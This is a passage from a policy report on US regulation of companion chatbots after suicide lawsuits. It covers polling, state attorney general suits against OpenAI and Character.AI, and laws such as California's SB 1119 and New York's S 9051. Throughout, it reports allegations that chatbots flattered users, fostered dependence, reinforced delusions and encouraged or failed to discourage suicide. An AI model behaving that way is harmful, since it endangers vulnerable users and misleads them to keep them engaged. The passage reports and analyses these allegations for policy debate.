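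Common Sense Media surveys families, tests chatbots and lobbies for laws, so it produces much of the evidence for the limits it seeks. That is a reason to read its methods closely, but not to dismiss its findings. The same applies to ParentsTogether Action. In September 2025, it and the Heat Initiative reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI's chatbots and adults using children's accounts. Like other tests with invented users, this one shows what a child could encounter but doesn't establish what is typical.

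The campaign has support on the right as well as the left, but its members don't always agree on how strict the rules should be. CalMatters (2025) reported that child safety advocates preferred another California bill, AB 1064, to SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but not AB 1064.

### What the public thinks

Several of the most quoted polls come from campaigners. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll and reported it in *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. Toscano and Hayden (2025) used the results to urge Congress to act. The National Parents Union (2026), a parents' advocacy group, surveyed parents of children in public schools. Common Sense Media asked voters about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and reported the results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*.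 The main independent poll on chatbots and mental health is the Pew Research Center's, which Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result | By party or age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters, 2025 | Should Congress leave states free to regulate AI, because a ban could weaken protections for children? | 70% yes | Republicans 68% |
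| Institute for Family Studies | 2,000 voting-age Americans, September 2025 | Should families have the right to sue if an AI product "contributed to harms such as suicide" in their child? | 90% agree | Trump voters 88%, Harris voters 95% |
| National Parents Union | 1,511 public school parents, 12–18 February 2026 | Should the law require chatbots to alert parents if a child discusses harmful or illegal behaviour? | 85% yes | Nearly the same across parties |
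| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Do chatbots do more to hurt or help people who use them for support with loneliness? | 39% hurt, 19% help, 27% not sure | Hurt: 49% of under-30s, 32% of those 65 and over |

The wording of the campaigners' questions probably increased agreement. The Institute for Family Studies also asked whether Congress should give priority to protecting children from harms such as suicide or to stopping state laws that might burden technology companies. About 90% chose protecting children, but the question did not mention any drawbacks of doing so. The National Parents Union did not draw a random sample, and it asked about parental alerts without mentioning the child's privacy.

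The right-to-sue question was also about cases in which the product contributed to the harm. Someone who doubts that chatbots cause suicides could still support the right to sue over one that a chatbot helped cause. This may be why support for the right to sue is much higher than the 39% who told Pew that chatbots mostly hurt lonely people. For depression, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt, 17% said they do more to help, and a third were unsure.

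Younger adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults, but they were also more likely to say chatbots hurt lonely people. Much of that gap exists because 40% of people aged 65 and over were not sure. Among those who answered "hurt" or "help", 68% of under-30s and 74% of those 65 and over said "hurt".

Support for AI rules varies less by party than opinion on most political questions in the United States. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, with almost no difference between the youngest and oldest adults. Support is lower for some specific measures than for regulating AI in general. *'Not Meant for Children'* (Vilcarino, 2026) reported that just over half of adults wanted age verification for AI services and chatbots. More than a third chose privacy and data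 security as their biggest concern about age verification systems.

### Did the cases drive the new laws?

Politicians openly credit the cases with prompting legislation. When Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, retold Sewell Setzer's story and mentioned Adam Raine's. A stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2026, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law. *A Victory for Children*, also from Padilla's office, summarizes the bill as covering excessive flattery, persistent memory and replies that isolate children from their families, all of which feature in the Raines' complaint.

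Critics also think the cases drove the legislation. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says lawsuits against AI developers are "sparking pushes" for new liability laws. But both sides have a reason to emphasise the link, because a child's story helps supporters pass a bill and helps opponents portray it as an emotional reaction.

The timing of the legislation fits Sewell's case better than Adam's. Bellan (2025) wrote in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* that SB 243 gained momentum after Adam's death, but legislators had introduced it in January 2025, when he was still alive and three months after Garcia sued. Utah, New York and Maine had enacted chatbot laws by the end of June, two months before the Raines sued.

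States are enacting more chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five states that enacted them in 2025, then 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026. Comparing those two figures overstates the growth, because most bills never become law. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services counted 16 chatbot bills that governors had signed in 2026, about three times the previous year's total.

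The contents of the bills are better evidence than their number. Future of Privacy Forum found that many of them addressed the same problems as the lawsuits, especially missing age checks and designs that foster dependence. But none of the bills it reviewed required a chatbot to end a risky conversation, even though the families complain that chatbots kept talking to people in danger.

Regret about social media had already made legislators more willing to act. At the Senate hearing, Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association recalled that he had warned the full committee about social media in 2023 and had since seen little federal action. Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* describes senators' past failure to regulate social media as a motive for moving quickly on chatbots. The public was also ready for regulation. In Pew Research Center's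 *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026), 78% of adults supported age verification for social media. Support was already at 71% in 2023, before any of the families sued over a chatbot.

Court defeats for social media companies explain less of why these deaths became a political issue. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube came in March 2026, after legislators had introduced most of that year's chatbot bills, though it may have helped some of them pass.

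The 2026 elections gave politicians another reason to act. Institute for Family Studies (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, focusing on six states, most with important elections ahead, and found that voters were willing to reject candidates over AI. People often tell pollsters that an issue will decide their vote when it won't, but candidates may not want to take the risk. Child safety was also a popular argument against federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) used its survey results to make this argument against a bill in the House of Representatives.

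These other causes help explain why legislators were ready to regulate, but not why so many targeted chatbots or required crisis protocols. The deaths probably explain much of that. The Meta document might have led to bills on sexual content even without the deaths, but it gave legislators little reason to write rules about suicide.

### Is this a moral panic?

Some critics believe that a few terrible stories have caused a moral panic, in which alarm about a new technology exceeds the evidence. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* compares Garcia's suit with earlier ones that blamed suicides on Judas Priest's music, the video game *EverQuest* and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Such suits generally failed. Freethink also argues that Sewell's chatbot tried to talk him out of suicide, and that SB 243 relied on two studies that had not been peer-reviewed.

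The comparison is a useful warning that grief and news coverage can easily make a weak causal claim seem certain. It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, because a chatbot, unlike a song, can respond to someone who mentions suicide. Freethink concedes that Sewell's chatbot "certainly failed to warn anyone".

Freethink would rather let researchers finish their work while companies improve their products voluntarily. But the voluntary measures it cites followed public pressure. Meta changed how its chatbots talk to teenagers in August 2025, after the Reuters report, and OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. Freethink is more persuasive when it proposes that people decide in advance what evidence would convince them that chatbots are, or are not, harming children.

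Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* calls the tragic cases "somewhat rare" and says legislators ignore the people chatbots help. It cites the 30 students who said Replika stopped their suicidal thoughts, but neither their accounts nor the known deaths can show whether chatbots save more people than they harm.

One reader replied to Techdirt that companies have recalled toys after a single child's death. That is a good argument for a safeguard that places little burden on users, but a weaker one for a safeguard that could hurt other people. The law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh worry about that harm. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, they argue that companies afraid of lawsuits will make chatbots avoid the subject of suicide, leaving distressed users worse off. They would give companies that try to help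 some protection from liability.

Techdirt predicted that California's law would make chatbots respond to any hint of distress by reciting a crisis number or ending the conversation. The evidence so far is mixed. Gemini stopped flagged conversations in early 2026, but leading chatbots often offered no crisis line in Scale AI's test.

### Could the focus on children leave adults out?

All three parents at the Senate hearing spoke about teenagers, and most of the polling questions are about children, but six of the seven people in the November 2025 lawsuits were adults. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported SB 243 partly because of reported harm to older people with cognitive impairment and people with delusional disorders, whom a ban on companions for minors would not protect.

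Protecting children could also burden adults. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Fulcrum that the GUARD Act would require all chatbot users to verify their age, typically with biometrics or government identification. This requirement could discourage adults from asking about sensitive medical problems, or perhaps from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

Supporters of starting with children can reply that minors have less experience and less legal freedom to make risky choices, so limits on their use are easier to justify. Protecting children first also doesn't have to exclude adults. SB 243 requires a crisis protocol for users of any age, and in the Institute for Family Studies poll, 90% of respondents agreed that AI companies should have a legal duty to act in the best interests of all their users.

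## How have regulators used consumer protection law?

Officials could act on chatbots before legislators passed any new law because existing laws against deceptive and unfair business practices cover chatbots as they do other products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers nationally, and the attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers, enforce those laws. "No law has an AI exemption," the privacy group EPIC wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. By early December 2026, at least 11 states had sued OpenAI, but no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT broke these laws.

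### Deception and unfairness

Under federal law, a business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them, even if the company didn't intend to mislead. Staying silent about a serious risk can also be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. Most states use similar tests.

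In suicide cases, deception is the easier of the two to prove. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects to OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida would have to show that the statement led reasonable parents to expect better protection than ChatGPT gave, but not that anyone died as a result. Tests of the models teenagers were using at the time could help its case. OpenAI could answer that the slogan is too vague to be false, and that it has publicly said since August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But parents are more likely to see an advertisement than a company's technical posts.

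An unfairness claim over suicide needs more evidence. Death is a substantial harm, and someone who is losing touch with reality can hardly be expected to avoid it by being careful. But it is hard to show that ChatGPT's design causes or is likely to cause such deaths, because no study has measured its effect on suicide rates. A court would also have to weigh the harm against the help other users get.

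Dependence is harder to fit into either idea. Florida argues that ChatGPT deceives people by writing "I" and using emotional language, as though it had feelings. Most adults know they are talking to a program, so the argument works better for young children. Florida also calls it unfair to build in features that promote compulsive use. But under a 1980 policy statement, the FTC does not ordinarily treat emotional harm alone as substantial, so officials usually look for financial loss or harm to health. As an example of financial loss, Florida says Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough, bought a subscription because ChatGPT told him he would need one to work out his theory.

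### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and how they enforce age limits.

The FTC was using its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer its questions, and their answers can lead to a case later. More than a year on, the FTC appears to have published no findings from the inquiry and to have sued none of the seven companies over chatbots and self-harm.

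The states have done much more than the FTC, partly because they have stronger remedies. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, while many state attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation.

### Letters from the attorneys general

The states began with warnings. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the makers of Chai and Replika. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes the letter, which mainly concerned sexual conversations with children and drew on the internal Meta document that Reuters had just revealed.

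Early that September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about reported deaths following conversations with ChatGPT. They had unusual leverage because both offices were reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent the letter most relevant to dependence. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) says they wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, demanding more quality control and other safeguards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the officials wrote that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns". A dark pattern is normally an interface feature that steers people against their own interests, such as a hard-to-find cancel button. Californian law defines it by its effect on a user's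 autonomy.

Applying the term to a chatbot's words is a stretch, because flattery can emerge from training without anyone asking for it, whereas a hidden cancel button is designed. But it is defensible, because neither deception nor unfairness generally depends on the company's intent. A letter has no legal force, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a risk. That matters in Florida, where penalties apply if a company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

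### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, in the first lawsuit by a state against a chatbot company. It alleged that the company had presented its app as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. A day earlier, Character.AI had told a federal court that it was settling with Megan Garcia. A settlement with one family doesn't prevent a state from suing over the same product, so Kentucky could still present the evidence to a jury.

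By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. A company that has already changed its product can argue that a court has nothing left to order, but it can still owe penalties for what it did before.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Four of its ten claims come under the state's consumer protection law. The others include negligence, design defect and public nuisance (endangering the health or safety of the whole community). Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, require parental consent before it collects data from children under 13, and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

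On dependence, the Florida Attorney General argues that OpenAI profits when ChatGPT prolongs conversations by agreeing with users and suggesting further topics, because longer conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. On suicide, the complaint relies on the private suits over the deaths of Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin. It also criticises the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, which alert parents only if their account is linked to the child's, and only in "limited situations".

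Florida's evidence is uneven. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and much of the rest comes from news reports, research and other people's lawsuits. The state says ChatGPT never refused to take part in Adam Raine's discussions of suicide, but omits that the chatbot sometimes suggested he get help, which his parents' complaint acknowledges. It cites the MIT trial as evidence that ChatGPT makes people dependent, although the researchers did not randomise how much people used it. It also says the free version has no age checks, although OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026. These problems do not weaken the simplest part of the case, which compares OpenAI's advertising with what ChatGPT did.

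In its reply, OpenAI addressed two shootings described in the complaint and said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, Action News Jax reported.

The case has moved slowly. It spent part of the summer in federal court, although Florida had deliberately made no federal claims, and a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as still under deliberation.

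Both requests go well beyond correcting an advertisement. Keeping every minor off ChatGPT would also exclude a 17-year-old who uses it only for chemistry homework, and a ban on new models could delay safer ones. Florida would have a stronger argument for a narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to withdraw its safety claims until it could support them.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states had coordinated, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states' main claim is that OpenAI deceptively called ChatGPT safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. They say the company created a false impression of safety partly through its former non-profit status, a broken promise to spend more of its computing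 power on safety research, and an age rating of 12+ or 13+ for its app. They also claim that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

The states describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it, reinforcing delusions, helping to plan violence and giving dangerous medical advice. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's suicide and others whose teenage son died after it allegedly told him a combination of drugs was safe. These are still allegations from private suits, and repeating them in eight more complaints adds no evidence.

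Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These last two issues have little to do with suicide, and a settlement could give up protections for vulnerable users in exchange for concessions on other issues.

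OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. It had also launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails, in August 2026. The company added that no system can be perfect and that rules should apply to the whole industry. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for new safeguards, but it does less to answer the claims about the past, since OpenAI introduced the parental controls after several of the deaths.

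When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the suit, she quoted Altman's recent remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark is also relevant to the legal case, because unfairness law requires a court to weigh harm against benefits, and OpenAI's lawyers would have to defend roughly the view Altman expressed.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans; the exception is Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. Texas sued later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's Democratic attorney general followed in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a suit over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger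 the public.

### The Meta settlement

The eight suits closely resemble the states' case against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general accused the company of misleading the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram, designing features that kept children hooked and collecting children's data without consent. Meta settled in August 2026. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion. Newsroom America says the same approach "won $942 million from Meta" but doesn't explain the figure, which may cover only part of the litigation.

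The settlement shows that a very large company may choose to pay rather than keep fighting the states. It did not establish that Meta had broken the law, and it is an imperfect guide to what will happen to OpenAI.

Social media features are easier to regulate without restricting speech than chatbot sycophancy is. A court can limit notifications or endless scrolling without restricting posts. Sycophancy exists only in what a chatbot writes, so an order against it would come closer to telling a company what its product may say, and OpenAI could raise a First Amendment defense. But OpenAI has a much weaker claim than Meta to Section 230 protection.

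The states also had better evidence against Meta, including years of internal research on teenagers, some of which a former employee had made public in 2021. Against OpenAI they have chat logs, press reports and the accounts of former staff, though they may get more once they can demand internal documents. Eight states, or even 11, also put less pressure on a company than 42 did on Meta, but OpenAI must defend itself in many courts at once and could lose in any of them.

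### What a state can win that a family can't

A state suing a chatbot company for deception has to prove only that the company's claims were likely to mislead people, while a bereaved family has to prove that the chatbot was a substantial cause of a person's death. If ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI said, the state could win even if Adam Raine would have died without using it. But Florida's negligence and design defect claims still require proof that ChatGPT caused harm, and an unfairness claim requires evidence that it harms users or is likely to.

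Penalties can also far exceed what one family would receive, because courts count violations across a whole state. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Florida says tens of thousands of its ChatGPT users are under 13, and that it has millions of users in all. At the maximum of $10,000 each, the penalty would be:

- for three misleading advertisements, 3 × $10,000 = $30,000
- for 20,000 users under 13, 20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million
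- for 2 million users of all ages, 2,000,000 × $10,000 = $20 billion.

A judge is unlikely to impose the last of these, but the possibility gives a company a reason to settle. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer protection law, compared with the $6 million that jurors in Los Angeles awarded one young woman the same week.

The other advantage is that a court can order changes to the product for everyone in the state. Families can ask for such an order too, as the Raines have, but they may reasonably accept a private settlement that leaves the product as it is. A state can insist on changes and publish them, and a company may find it simpler to make them nationwide. States also aren't bound by a chatbot's terms of use, so a company can't force them into private arbitration as Character.AI did with the Texas mother who testified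 to the Senate.

However, attorneys general have their own reasons to settle for money. Most are elected, and some rely on private law firms. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring one for the state's OpenAI investigation on a contingency fee, under which the firm normally takes a share of whatever the state recovers. This allows a small office to take on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives the firm a financial reason to prefer a penalty to a better crisis protocol. The families may see none of the money, and a ruling on OpenAI's advertising would not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to their child's death.

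## What do the new state laws require?

Florida and the other states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws that predate chatbots, but legislatures have meanwhile passed laws specifically about chatbots. Most of these laws require a companion chatbot to tell users that it isn't human and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. In autumn 2026, California and New York also restricted how a chatbot may talk to children.

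### The first laws

In May 2025, New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots when Governor Kathy Hochul signed rules as part of the state budget. According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*, companies must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, and must refer anyone who expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. The law took effect on 5 November 2025. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Hochul wrote an open letter to AI companies reminding them of the law.

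That law covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier chats, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for other purposes. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, instead defines the systems it covers by what they can do. They must give adaptive, human-like responses, be able to sustain a relationship over several conversations and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

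SB 243 has four main parts:

- A company must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. This applies to users of any age, and the company must publish the details.
- If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
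- From July 2027, the company must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.
- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. That description fits the rules for minors. By OpenAI's figures, few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours without a break, so most would never see the reminder. The description fits the crisis protocol less well, since it also protects adults, though the law sets no standard for how reliably it must work.

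### The laws of 2026

About a dozen states had companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve but names eleven, including California and New York, which acted in 2025. Hawaii has since brought the number to twelve, which matches the July count in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists fifteen states, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, because it also includes laws on mental health chatbots and on chatbots in general.

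The table compares the eleven states that MultiState names, before the newest laws in California and New York take effect.

| State | Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Crisis protocol covers |
|---|---|---|
| California | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicide, self-harm |
| Colorado | Every 3 hours, all users | Suicide, self-harm |
| Connecticut | Every 3 hours, hourly for minors | Suicide, self-harm, harm to others |
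| Georgia | Every 3 hours, hourly for minors | Suicide, self-harm, including eating disorders |
| Idaho | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicide, self-harm |
| Iowa | Every 3 hours, all users | Suicide, self-harm |
| Nebraska | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicide, self-harm |
| New York | Every 3 hours, all users | Suicide, self-harm |
| Oregon | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicide, self-harm |
| Rhode Island | Every 3 hours, all users | Suicide, self-harm, harm to others |
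| Washington | Every 3 hours, hourly for minors | Suicide, self-harm, including eating disorders |

Georgia's hourly reminders appear in Gluck and Fryc's tracker but not in MultiState's comparison. Hawaii also requires hourly reminders for minors.

Most of these states also restrict emotional manipulation of minors, such as encouraging them to depend on the chatbot. They differ more on how a company must determine who is a minor. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages on any publicly available conversational AI service. Hawaii's bill applied its disclosure rules for minors only where a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Some safety advocates call this a loophole, because a company may have good reason to suspect that a user is 14 even if they never say so.

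Few of these laws have had time to affect anyone. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists start dates of 1 January 2027 for Oregon and Washington, and 1 July 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska. Arizona will have no such law for now because Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed the bill.

### From a veto to Adam's Law

California's second law began with AB 1064, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The bill would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. Because developers can't rule out any particular reply, a strict reading might have kept minors off almost every chatbot. Newsom objected that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors, but said he would work on another one in 2026.

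Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, child safety advocates and other groups criticised both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. They had reason to worry, because California's legislature generally can't amend a law passed by voters unless the measure allows it or voters agree. Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped the plan.

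Legislators used much of its framework in SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023. Adam's Law is therefore partly based on a proposal backed by the company that Adam Raine's parents are suing. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to none in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The Assembly amended it twice in August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

### What Adam's Law requires

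Most of the law starts on 1 July 2027 and applies to companies that let under-18s use their companion chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, including physical harm, severe psychological harm and invasions of privacy, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Under SB 1119, a company that relies only on publicly available tests must explain why, which guards against models trained to pass them.

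The law also sets default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours of chat a day, with push notifications off. Shortly before his death, Adam Raine was averaging nearly twice the daily limit. Only a parent with a linked account can change the default settings.

Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default. Companies can turn it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have controls that stop it from weakening the safeguards, such as limits on conversation length.

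To limit manipulation, the law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from sharing safety concerns with an appropriate adult. The chatbot also must not express romantic interest or claim to be conscious. "Reasonable measures" is a lower standard than a guarantee, so one bad reply would not necessarily break the law.

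The final rule on sycophancy is narrower than the one legislators considered in June. The June text covered excessive validation of a child's preferences or desires when it served to increase engagement. The signed law covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This rule might not apply to a chatbot that agrees with a teenager that life is pointless, because agreeing isn't praise or flattery, but a separate rule against encouraging suicidal thoughts could.

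Legislators also weakened the requirement to alert parents. The June version would have required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk of serious harm. Under the final law, a company must respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by either notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar crisis line. It must tell the child if it alerts a parent, and it need not alert one if doing so could put the child in serious danger. These terms protect a child who fears a violent parent, but they also let a company offer the crisis line in every case and never notify a parent.

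Adam's Law more directly addresses the trouble that families such as Megan Garcia's have had getting chat records. If a company alerts a parent, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Parents can request a child's data under California's privacy law, but Adam's Law doesn't guarantee them the full record.

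### Audits, penalties and gaps

Independent auditors must check companies' compliance by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots first released after that date, and normally every two years after that. The June text required annual audits. Companies with revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialised companion apps, even though they have done worse than general-purpose assistants in tests.

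The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general will receive a longer summary and can request the full report if there is cause. The final law omits a provision that would have given researchers anonymised audit data. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which applies. Both have the same deadlines and revenue exemption.

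Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If one violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be:

- 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million if it was negligent
- 10,000 × $15,000 = $150 million if it was intentional.

Children and their parents can also sue over violations of the law's main safety rules, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and the law sets no minimum payment like the $1,000 in SB 243. The final text drops the June version's explicit mention of punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim.

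Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July. This appears to leave children with less protection for six months. The crisis protocol for all users remains in force throughout.

A company can avoid nearly all of the new duties by keeping minors out, but it would still have to determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Eichen and Leong explain that the age information will often come from the phone's operating system, which will pass on the account holder's age bracket. For web browser users, companies will probably have to follow the attorney general's planned rules for social media, which allow methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents. A company that doesn't want to check ages can give every user the protections meant for children.

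### New York's ban on unsafe features

Hochul signed New York's second law, S 9051, on 28 October 2026. LaCasse reports that Hochul shared a letter at the signing from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". The law bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including much of what makes a chatbot a companion, but it doesn't ban minors from using companion chatbots altogether.

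| | California's SB 1119 | New York's S 9051 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to sustain a relationship and meet social needs | Almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, with narrow exemptions |
| Reminders | Periodic notices that the chatbot is AI | No fixed interval; the 2025 law still applies |
| Suicide | Crisis referral, plus a parental alert or direct access to a crisis line | No output that promotes or facilitates suicide; the 2025 law requires a crisis protocol |
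| Emotional manipulation | Reasonable measures against romance, dependence and excessive flattery | No flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions or claims of a relationship |
| Age assurance | Determine each user's age or protect everyone as a child | Confirm that a user is an adult before offering the banned features |
| Enforcement | Public prosecutors and harmed children or their parents | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

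New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), as the legislature passed it, requires companies to give the restricted version to anyone whose age they haven't checked. They must offer more than one way of proving age, including one that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. The attorney general can also ask a court to make a company give up its profits from a violation, or destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data.

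Some bans are so broad that they could cover harmless replies. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old "I think your second paragraph is stronger", it is arguably giving a personal opinion. A tutoring program that calls itself the pupil's tutor may be claiming a professional relationship. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

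Two of the bans could also make it harder to help a suicidal child. One prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Clinicians recommend such questions when someone hints at suicide, but a company might be unsure whether a hint counts as a prompt. The other prohibits using information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. Taken literally, it would stop a chatbot from connecting a vague message today with a suicidal statement yesterday. California's limits on memory avoid this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

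The attorney general is unlikely to sue a company because its chatbot asked a child in danger a sensible question, and can issue rules that clarify the law. Clear rules would still be better than relying on the attorney general's restraint, because the threat of a penalty could lead companies to make their chatbots avoid such questions.

### Ban or conditions

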